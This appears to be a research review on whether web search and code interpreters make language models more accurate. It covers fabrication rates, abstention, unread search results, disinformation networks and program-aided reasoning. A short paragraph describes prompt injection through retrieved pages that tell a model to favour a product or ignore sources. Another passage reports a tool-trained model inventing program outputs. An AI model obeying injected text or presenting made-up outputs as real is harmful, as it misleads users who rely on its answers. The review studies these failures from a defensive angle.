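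To test GPT-5-mini as a grader, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours annotating more than 120 claims about research papers. GPT-5-mini agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. On the second question, the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the grader agreed with them.

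The rates below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, both of which now have successors.

| Subject | Opus 4.5, search off | Opus 4.5, search on | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | GPT-5.2-thinking, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
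| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, search halved the rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But with search, the rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on programming.

These rates are far higher than OpenAI's because the test is stricter. It counts a true claim with the wrong source as a fabrication, and a closed-book model has to produce both its facts and its citations from memory. So a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims were false, and part of the benefit of search here is that it makes sources easier to find. In programming, a whole answer counted as a fabrication if it included even one nonexistent function or software package.

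Many of the remaining errors arose after the search succeeded. On research papers, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference to about 7% for both models. But in 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims, the source still didn't support what the model wrote. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because the models often found a paper but couldn't open the PDF, so they described its contents without having read it.

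Search helps much more when the answer is new. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several chatbots on questions about American and Canadian news over 14 days and reports accuracy of 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. xAI's Grok 4 made 0.8 errors a day with search and 12.2 without it. Better recall would not make up for the loss of search on questions like these, because a model can't remember events that happened after its training ended. Still, the paper identifies retrieval as the main source of the errors that remained with search on.

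*AusClinBench* (2026) found a similar benefit for clinical rules. Its researchers tested ten models in July 2026 on current Australian health policy and scored the answers with fixed rules instead of a grading model. Every model improved with live web search, reaching between 84% and 95% accuracy. Some questions were designed as traps, where the easiest answer to find online was an outdated or foreign rule. Search helped on these questions too, although the researchers had expected it to hurt.

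By contrast, *WildSEEK* (2026) found that search made no meaningful difference to the factual accuracy of GPT, Gemini and Claude models on information-seeking questions, including both simple factual questions and ones that called for analysis. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference, because most of the other tests deliberately asked about news, local policy or obscure details, which models are unlikely to have memorized. If people mostly ask about things a model already knows well, the average benefit of search will be small, as it was on LongFact. In some tests, search made answers worse, as with the numerical estimates by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026).

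*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test of five commercial models with and without search. Without search, every model chose an option directly. With search, three of the models first wrote a free-text answer, and a second request converted it into one of the options. For two of those three, the second request included neither the question nor the options. A difference between the scores with and without search could therefore come from the conversion instead of the search.

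In the same test, models were instructed to search only for current information or for obscure facts missing from their training. A model with access to search might not use it, so comparing results with search on and off measures the benefit of access under particular instructions. The benefit of an actual search could be larger or smaller.

### Search as a way of catching false statements

A model can also use search to check existing text. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* by planting errors in factual passages in English and Chinese. In one passage, they replaced Tizen, the operating system in Samsung's televisions, with LG's webOS. The model had to decide whether a passage contained an error, find it and correct it. Because the researchers knew what they had changed, the grading model only had to compare the answer with a known correction.

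A model got one point for a correct verdict, half a point for "uncertain" and nothing for a wrong verdict, so answering "uncertain" every time would score 50%. On the English passages, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 53.75%, the largest Qwen3 model scored 61.75%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 85%.

Qiu and colleagues then gave search results to five Qwen3 models. On average, the models got better at all three tasks and answered "uncertain" less often. Search generally helped more than letting the models reason at length before answering. The weaker models gained more than the stronger ones, which improved only a little, but some weaker models still did worse with search than the best models without it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that search results can be incomplete or irrelevant, and weaker models may struggle to pick out what is useful.

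In OpenAI's results, browsing removed far fewer errors from GPT-5-thinking's biographies than from o3's, which fits the pattern of smaller gains for stronger models. But it removed nearly the same proportion of errors from both, which fits the pattern less well. Qiu and colleagues tested search on only one family of models, and spotting a planted error is a different task from writing an accurate answer. A drop in "uncertain" verdicts is also an improvement only if the model is right more often, because misleading search results could make it wrongly confident.

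### How much models improved without search

Models have also become more reliable for reasons unrelated to tools. They recall more facts, and some have learned to abstain from answering. If most of the progress came from these changes, crediting tools with it would be a mistake, and isolation would reduce reliability less than the history of the field suggests.

OpenAI's FActScore results show how hard it is to separate the effect of browsing from the effect of a better model. Without browsing, o3 made 242 errors per 1,000 claims, while GPT-5-thinking with browsing made 10. Giving o3 a browser removes 185 errors, and then switching to GPT-5-thinking removes another 47. Switching models first removes 205 errors, and adding browsing then removes only 27. Better models and browsing fix many of the same errors, so whichever change comes first accounts for most of the reduction.

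Much of the improvement in OpenAI's smaller models comes from declining to answer. In the closed-book SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, entirely because it declined more often. It chose fairly well when to decline, since the answers it did give were right about 46% of the time, compared with about 24% for o4-mini.

The larger models changed much less. In the same closed-book test, OpenAI reported that GPT-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, while o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. The two GPT-5-thinking scores come from different reports, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a 40-point gap is too large for that to matter much. About 3% of the answers in SimpleQA's answer key are thought to be wrong, so the model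 with search is close to the highest score it could get.

Abstaining and searching can both prevent a false answer, but a successful search also gives the user the correct one. A developer who only wants to avoid misleading users could therefore get much of the benefit by training an isolated model to admit when it doesn't know. Users who need the answer would still have to look it up themselves unless the developer connected the model to a search tool.

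Abstention also seems least dependable on obscure facts, where search can help most. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. The researchers suggest that real but obscure items leave faint traces in the training data, which give a guess some chance of being right and make the model more likely to guess.

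Newer models do not always abstain more. AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of 6,000 expert-level questions. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* explains that the test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, but when it failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time. It therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly. On the same measure, the rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so developers differ in how far they have trained their models to abstain.

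Models have also become better at recalling facts without tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of Anthropic's system cards, gives results for difficult factual questions that the company wrote for internal use. Without search or other tools, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure about 12.9% and got the other 27% or so wrong.

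## When search makes answers worse

Search raises accuracy on average, but it also leads models to give wrong answers to some questions they would have answered correctly, or rightly declined to answer, without it. The causes matter for the argument about isolation because some of these errors come from what people publish on the open web, while others come from searching itself and occur even with a stored copy of Wikipedia.

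### Questions that have no answer

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some ask about things nobody can know yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Some, such as how many eggs tigers lay, rest on a false premise. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as whether a question about the capital of Georgia means the country or the US state. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject, such as how many cubs a tiger has, so that style alone would not reveal which were unanswerable.

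The researchers ran the test on nine models with and without search, mostly using a 2025 copy of Wikipedia for the searches. For unanswerable questions, they counted how often each model abstained, which included asking for clarification. They also calculated a weighted token count per correct response by adding the tokens (chunks of text) the model wrote, a quarter of those it read, and 500 for each search.

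| Average of nine models | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response | 382 | 765 |

Xie and colleagues describe the changes in the first two rows as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss. Those figures are relative; in percentage points, the gain is 13.3 and the loss 7.0. Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models dropped by an average of only about 2.5 points. That is a small effect to detect with an automated grader that agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, although seven of the eight got worse.

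A test of o4-mini makes the evidence for this effect more convincing. As the search limit rose from 0 to 19, the model's accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and leveled off after about seven, but its abstention rate kept falling.

This is probably because people write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows, so a search for an unanswerable question tends to return pages that seem to contain an answer. When all the retrieved documents seemed to contain an answer, six of the models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When all of them suggested that the question had no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. But such documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned. Some of this difference in abstention may be because some questions are more obviously unanswerable than others.

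Xie and colleagues tried to fix the shortage by adding ten artificial documents of the helpful kind for every question. Abstention rose by just 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked the new documents too low. Changing the models' instructions worked much better. Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable raised the rate from 50.2% to 60.2%, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases. The instructions more than offset the harm from searching, but they don't necessarily remove it, because they might also help a model without search.

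### Pages that the model finds but doesn't read

A model can answer wrongly even when its search returns the right page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026, and Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered that Chriss was still chief executive, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

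The researchers built 225 test facts of this type, each of which changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by any of the models' developers. A model that relied on memory would tend to give the outdated version. Walters and colleagues first ran Luna with OpenAI's search tool at its default settings. It searched every time, but in 53.6% of cases it opened no page and relied on snippets, the short extracts shown with each search result.

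Live search results vary, so the researchers also ran a controlled version. For each fact, they gave Luna and six configurations of freely downloadable models the same ten results, whatever query the model wrote. If the correct page wasn't in the top ten, they inserted it, so a model could always reach the answer.

Search raised every configuration's accuracy on true-or-false claims by 27 to 42 points. But answers from snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For athletes who had changed clubs, the freely downloadable models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time when they relied on snippets and 2.1% when they opened and cited a page. The snippets for these athletes mentioned the old club almost as often as the new one.

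This doesn't prove that skipping the page causes the error. Qwen3-8B, the least accurate model on open questions, also opened pages least often, which widens the accuracy gap in the combined figures. Google's Gemma 4 31B relied on snippets 64.6% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b only 2.6%, yet their accuracy on open questions was nearly the same, at 92.0% and 92.4%.

The researchers tested the cause more directly in a separate experiment. They showed three models claims that athletes still played for their former clubs and counted how often each model endorsed them.

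| Evidence available | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| List of search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Correct page placed in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Placing the page in the prompt nearly eliminated the errors of two models and halved those of the third, but this requires identifying the right page in advance. A simpler fix, repeating the full question after each page the model opened, corrected 41 of 157 failed answers in a related task.

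Qwen3-8B did far worse with search results than with no evidence. Without evidence, it may have rejected or declined to verify nearly every claim, so its low error rate without search doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge. Still, users would have received fewer false confirmations from the isolated model.

Some errors persist even when the page is in the prompt. Walters and colleagues gave models a fact sheet naming the old club and a Wikipedia page naming the new one, and measured how strongly each layer of the network favored each club. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the upper layers favored the new club at first, but the last few favored the old one. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer. The researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the answer would change, so their results describe the failure more than they explain it.

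### Estimates that no page contains

In most tests of search, some page states the answer. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* covers estimates of statistics that usually can't be looked up directly, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the true figures from raw data and chose ones that published sources don't give in that form. A search may therefore turn up a figure for a different group or cutoff, and the model may shift a reasonable estimate toward it.

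The experiment was small, with four models and 25 questions from each of four datasets. (The methods section mentions six models, but the results cover four.) The estimate made with search was better than the one made without it in only 39.8% of comparisons. Search increased the median error of Claude Sonnet by 140% and that of Gemini Pro by 77%, both statistically significant. Gemini Flash showed no clear change. GPT-5.2 was the least accurate of the four without search, and its median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6 with search, but that could easily be chance because there were only 32 usable comparisons.

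Results also varied by subject. Search improved answers in 47% of comparisons on national health statistics, which is close to neutral, but in only 25% on a detailed American health survey. The researchers suggest that retrieved text interferes with what an accurate model learned in training, but they tested no remedy for this. They did correct the models' overconfidence by widening the ranges around their estimates, but this didn't make the estimates more accurate. Giving a model the survey data and letting it calculate the figure seems more promising than giving it more search results.

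### The decision to search

A model that searched only when it needed to would avoid some of these problems. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* tested models on 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training had ended, as far as the researchers knew. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were good at searching only when needed. They searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones.

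Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, searched for 20% of the news questions. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39. On the 152 news questions it didn't look up, it gave 42 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstained 90 times, so not searching more often left users without an answer than gave them a false one.

The apparent good judgment of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast about when to search was partly a response to wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent". The two models searched for 98% to 99% of those questions, but only 77% to 82% of the news questions without a hint. Users who don't know that something has changed recently probably won't include a hint when they ask about it.

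The figures for the other two products are unusable. The test software recorded a search for every Gemini response whether or not one had taken place, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's search results may never have reached its final answers. Because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to search only for current or obscure information. Grok 4 Fast did receive it and searched about as often as GPT-5 mini, so the instruction alone can't explain why Mistral Small searched so rarely.

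The researchers didn't test a remedy. One option is to state the date in every prompt. Walters and colleagues did this, and Luna searched all 1,747 times. But Luna is a newer model and nearly all of those questions concerned recent changes, so the date may not have been the reason. Another option is to make the model search every time, but that would bring back the problem with unanswerable questions and raise the cost.

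### False and planted pages

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims circulating online. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard blamed web search, arguing that chatbots that had once declined to discuss the news now searched the web and treated unreliable sites as credible.

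Corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%, if every response that neither declined to answer nor repeated the false claim corrected it, as NewsGuard's scoring implies. The share of questions that the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, and that 31-point drop was matched by a 17-point rise in falsehoods and a 14-point rise in corrections.

NewsGuard's audit can't isolate the effect of search because NewsGuard did not run the same chatbots with search off. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also updated their chatbots to answer more prompts instead of declining. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Perplexity had been a search product from the start, so new access to the web can't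 explain its decline.

The audits are also small. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard tested ten false claims with three styles of prompt: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious request designed to get around safeguards. Claude's error rate of 10% therefore represents three of 30 responses. The overall rate also fluctuates. It was 20% in July 2025, one month before the reported 35%, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and more than 28% in January 2026, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Two single months a year apart are weak evidence of a trend, and the malicious prompts make the rates a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

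There is better evidence that planted pages can reach chatbots' answers. The Pravda network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that NewsGuard believes exist to feed disinformation to AI systems. In August 2025, six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact the network's invented story that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. They left out malicious prompts. In July 2026, six chatbots with web access debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. A response counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the beginning, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses still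 gave useful context and that such questions are rare in normal use.

NPR also entered the questions into ordinary search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By a similar standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. So someone who would otherwise search for the claim may be better off asking a chatbot, even though the chatbot draws on the same web, including its falsehoods.

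Publishing corrections is one remedy, but it doesn't always work. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes an unfounded allegation against a US Senate candidate that three AI tools repeated when NewsGuard asked about it. When AFP asked the tools about it after fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, they cited the fact-checkers. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, got misinformation from several models even after it had written about the false claims.

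Blocking known sites can miss the same content posted elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, but then began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again. He says the second answer is usually better, though he bases this on experience rather than measurement.

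Retrieved pages also create a risk of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a page or file as an instruction. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text together, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow. A page could tell AI systems to recommend a certain product or ignore other sources. A model that follows such an instruction gives a slanted answer, even if the question was reasonable and the search found relevant pages. Developers can train models to ignore such text, filter pages before the model receives them, or restrict searches to trusted sites. A short list of allowed commands, like WebGPT's, limits what a misled model can do, but its answer can still be slanted. NewsGuard and NPR tested for false claims, not hidden instructions, so their figures don't show how common prompt injection is or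 how well the defenses work.

### Conditions for a net benefit

Search is most likely to help when the model can't supply a fact from its training, reliable pages state it outright, and the model opens one of them. It is most likely to hurt when no page could contain the answer, or when the answer requires a calculation from data that the search doesn't return. Search can help or hurt with breaking news. Recent events aren't in a model's training data, but in the first hours after a false story appears, the people who invented it may have written most of the pages about it. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

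The mix of questions matters too. Leaving out Hermes3-3B, search gained the models in Xie and colleagues' test about 12.6 points on answerable questions and lost them 2.5 on unanswerable ones. If a share u of all questions is unanswerable, search increases the total number of good responses as long as

12.6 × (1 − u) > 2.5 × u

This holds until about five in six questions are unanswerable, surely a far higher share than most users ask. But in the formula, a false answer counts as no worse than a missing one. If each false answer to an unanswerable question did ten times as much harm as a correct answer did good, search would stop helping overall once about a third of the questions were unanswerable. That threshold might be much lower for a medical service than for a trivia game.

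Cutting the connection to the live web would remove only some of these problems. A carefully chosen frozen corpus should keep out most planted pages and injected instructions. It wouldn't stop a model from answering unanswerable questions or trusting a retrieved snippet, since both failures appeared in tests with stored documents. The live web did make models somewhat more likely to answer unanswerable questions. For the six models that Xie and colleagues tested on both, switching from stored Wikipedia to web search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 0.9 points and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones by 3.7 points.

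## Whether running code makes calculations and analysis checkable

A model can misread or ignore the text it finds through search. Running code can correct some errors that no web page could, because it gives the model the actual result of a program. Other people can also read the program and run it again. This makes mistakes in a calculation much easier to catch than mistakes in choosing which calculation to do, because running the program tests only the calculation.

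### What the interpreter does and what it leaves to the model

The model translates the question into a program, and an interpreter does the calculation. Anyone who reruns the program on the same data will get the same result, unless the program uses random numbers or something that changes over time.

Suppose someone owes $2,000 on a credit card that adds 1% interest every month, which the bank advertises as 12% a year. They ask a model how much they will owe after three years if they pay nothing back. Working in prose, the model wrongly assumes that the card adds 12% once a year. It writes $2,240 after the first year, $2,508.80 after the second and $2,790.86 after the third. The last figure also contains an arithmetic error, since 2,508.80 × 1.12 is 2,809.86.

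Now suppose the model makes the same assumption but writes a program:

`debt = 2000 * 1.12 ** 3`

The two asterisks mean "to the power of". The interpreter returns 2809.86, rounded to the nearest cent, which corrects the slip. The answer is still $51.68 too low, because monthly interest would bring the debt to $2,861.54, and running the program again repeats the mistake.

The program does make the mistake easier to find. It contains three numbers, and a reader who knows how the card works can see that 1.12 and 3 should be 1.01 and 36, change them and rerun it. With the prose version, the reader would also have to check every multiplication. The advantage is smaller for a program of several hundred lines, and many people who ask a chatbot about a debt can't read code.

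### PAL and the first measurements

PAL (program-aided language models) was one of the first systems to divide the work this way. At the time, researchers often used chain-of-thought prompting, where they showed a model a few solved problems with the steps written out before asking it a new one. With that method, the model has to both plan the steps and do the arithmetic.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) rewrote the steps in these examples as short Python programs and left out the final answers. One example asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. Its program stores the numbers under names such as `money_initial` and `bagel_cost`, multiplies the price by the number of bagels and subtracts the result from 23. Given a new question, the model wrote a similar program, and a Python interpreter ran it once to get the answer. The researchers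 didn't retrain the model. They found that meaningful variable names were critical.

They tested the method on 13 sets of problems, using OpenAI's Codex as the model. The table gives Codex's accuracy on four of them.

| Problems | Answer only | Steps in prose | Program run by an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-HARD (the same, with a larger number) | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
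| Working out dates | 49.9% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Counting objects | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |

To build GSM-HARD, the researchers replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Prose reasoning lost about two-thirds of its accuracy, while PAL lost about a seventh. (The paper's text and table differ slightly on these scores.) For 16 of the 25 questions the researchers compared, the prose solutions to the two versions had nearly identical steps, which suggests that the model had understood the problem and failed at the arithmetic. For the other nine, the steps changed too, so large numbers may make a problem harder to set up. That would explain why PAL lost some accuracy even though an interpreter multiplies large numbers as reliably as small ones.

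PAL is also relevant to the argument that developers should give a weaker model tools instead of building a stronger one. On GSM8K, Codex with PAL beat PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model that reasoned in prose, by 15 points. But Codex beat PaLM-540B by almost nine points when both reasoned in prose, so the interpreter accounts for less than half of the 15-point lead.

Repeated attempts can remove some arithmetic slips without an interpreter. When the researchers generated 40 solutions to each GSM8K question and took the most common answer, prose reasoning reached 78.0% and PAL 80.4%. This reduced the interpreter's advantage from 6.4 points to 2.4, but required 40 solutions per question instead of one. The researchers didn't report the same test on GSM-HARD, where a majority vote would probably help less because slips are so common.

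In the counting problems, the answer still depends on the model's judgment about what to count. One problem is to count the vegetables among chairs, tables, fridges and various foods. The model writes a program that lists the vegetables with their quantities, and the interpreter adds them up. If the model listed a chair by mistake, the interpreter would include it in the total.

### Whether the program or its execution helps

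In PAL, the model wrote programs instead of prose, and an interpreter did the calculating. Writing programs could have produced the improvement by itself, if it makes a model set out a problem more carefully.

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two by adding a condition in which the model wrote a program and then worked out the program's output in its own text. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, covering 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and optimization.

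| How the system reached its answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model reasoned in prose, with code forbidden | 17.21% |
| The model wrote a program and simulated running it | 17.37% |
| An interpreter ran the same program | 48.84% |

Running the program in an interpreter beat answering in prose by 31.6 percentage points. Having the model simulate the program beat prose by 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), so writing the program made no detectable difference by itself. In 33.08% of cases, the interpreter got the right answer from a program that the model had simulated wrongly. In 1.61% of cases, the model's simulation was right and the interpreter's answer was wrong.

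This is strong evidence about what caused the gap, because the interpreter and the model started from the same program. The size of the gap generalizes less well. Most of the six models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each had to write its reasoning and answer in a single response. Models that reason at length probably make fewer mistakes on problems of this size. But the gap grew as the problems got harder, so a stronger model may show the same weakness on harder problems.

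Some newer models still benefit from running code. Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash word problems with six-digit numbers. With two arithmetic operations, it solved 95 out of 100 in prose and all 100 with programs. With six operations, it solved 76 in prose and 94 with programs. The researchers switched off the model's option to reason at length before answering, which probably lowered the prose scores.

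Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, explain why a model can't simply imitate an interpreter. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. Doing the same checks in prose takes some text for every number, which adds up to more than any model can process at once. With an interpreter, a model can therefore use methods that it couldn't finish in text.

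They also give a proof, based on an idealized function whose output is a random string of m bits. A system with a tool that computes the function gets the string by calling it. A model without the tool can only guess, so

P(correct solution without the tool) = P(correct solution with the tool) × 2^(−m)

For a string of 20 bits, the guess succeeds about once in a million attempts. Real functions can be inspected, so a model could in principle work through one step by step in text, but in practice the length of the calculation is usually the bigger obstacle.

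### Invented program outputs

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* that training a model with an interpreter can teach it to make up program outputs when it no longer has the interpreter. These simulated outputs are more dangerous when they look like real ones.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, on solutions in which a larger model had repeatedly run short pieces of Python. They then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, without letting it run code. Its accuracy fell from 54.3% before the training to 34.1% after. The model wrote programs anyway, made up their outputs and based its next steps on them. In 44% of attempts it reached the length limit before finishing, which had never happened before the training.

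Adding ordinary text-only solutions to the training examples recovered most, but not all, of the lost text-only performance. It raised text-only accuracy to 49.0% and cut unfinished attempts to 19%. Accuracy with the interpreter barely changed, falling from 53.5% to 53.0%.

A developer who isolates a model by removing a tool doesn't necessarily get back the model that existed before tool training. The model can be about 20 points worse at problems it used to solve unaided. Comparing such a model with and without its interpreter would also exaggerate the interpreter's benefit, since part of the gap exists because training weakened the model's unaided performance.

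Text that looks like program output does not prove that a program ran. Readers can check whether one did if the product shows the software's own log of programs and their actual outputs separately from the model's answer, but if it shows only the answer, they have to trust the model's account.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a model may hardly use an interpreter when it has one. Before any tool training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking ran code less than once in ten attempts when Python was available, and the larger Qwen3-30B-Thinking ran almost none. Yet access to Python lowered accuracy on BeyondAIME from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger one. Merely offering the tool apparently disrupted their usual reasoning.

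### Programs that run and answer the wrong question

An interpreter reports an error when it can't run a program, but not when the program runs and calculates the wrong thing. Mistakes of the second kind can far outnumber crashes.

Liu and Ran trained small Qwen3 models to solve word problems by writing programs in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use for proofs. They measured both how often the programs ran and how often the answers were correct. When the number of operations rose from two to four, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 44.0%, but the share of its programs that ran fell only from 98.3% to 96.3%. Nearly all the additional wrong answers came from programs that ran without errors.

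The largest model they trained, Qwen3-8B, did much better. On 500 problems with six-digit numbers, it scored 38.4% in prose, 95.0% with Python and 94.6% with Lean. All 500 Python programs ran without reporting an error, including the 25 that gave wrong answers. Using Lean instead of Python made no significant difference, because the model used Lean only as a calculator and proved nothing about the problems.

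Running code can even hide evidence of a mistake that was visible in the model's written reasoning. Cheng and colleagues describe a problem in which Qwen3-30B-Thinking had to count patterns while treating some as equivalent. Its written reasoning gave 2,420 ÷ 32, or 75.625, which was evidence of a mistake because a count has to be a whole number. The model then wrote a single program that contained the same faulty assumptions and rounded the result down to 75, and it gave that as its answer. The correct answer was 88. After tool training, a version of the model ran code throughout its reasoning, used the intermediate results to guide its next steps and reached 88.

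This sort of mistake is easier to make in data analysis than in a word problem, which usually includes all the relevant numbers and specifies what to find. For example, a clinic manager might upload a spreadsheet of 100 visits and ask for the average waiting time. Ninety patients waited 30 minutes on average. The other ten left before seeing a doctor, and the clinic entered 999 for each. A program that averages the column returns 126.9 minutes with no error message.

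The manager would probably question that figure, but she might not question the 30 minutes that a better program would return after removing the 999s. That average leaves out everyone who gave up, so it answers her question only if she wanted to know about patients who stayed. The spreadsheet doesn't show whether she did. Someone who reads the program can at least see that it drops ten rows, but they have to know to ask why.

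Survey statistics have the same problem. A program that calculates the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious must set a cutoff for "extremely" and decide what to do with missing answers, so two programs could both run correctly and return very different percentages.

A model can catch some of these mistakes if it can look at its results and revise the program. PAL ran each program once, whereas many current systems allow several rounds. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* that stronger models more often checked intermediate results and abandoned attempts that weren't working. When the researchers trained three models on examples of this behavior, two improved.

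Such checks work best when some property of the answer is known in advance, such as that a count must be a whole number or that percentages must add up to 100. They help much less when the model has misinterpreted the question, because the check will probably repeat the mistake. In the clinic example, a model that interprets the manager's question as being about the average for patients who stayed will test whether it removed the 999s, and the test will pass.

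### Better answers with weaker reasoning

A correct answer is also harder to check if the work behind it doesn't explain why it is correct. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) examined this with competition mathematics. They collected 1,679 problems that Python could help solve but not solve alone, and gave 1,000 of them to seven models with and without a code interpreter.

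The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed and GPT-4.1-mini got slightly worse. The gains were far smaller than in Tong and colleagues' experiment, probably because the researchers chose problems that calculation alone couldn't solve.

The researchers compared the reasoning only in solutions with correct answers. GPT-5 was asked to choose the solution with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy or arithmetic, and it chose the version without tools 52.4% of the time. Solutions written with tools also omitted slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8% versus 46.2%). With the interpreter, arithmetic errors became less common, but logic errors and unsupported assumptions became more common for nearly every model.

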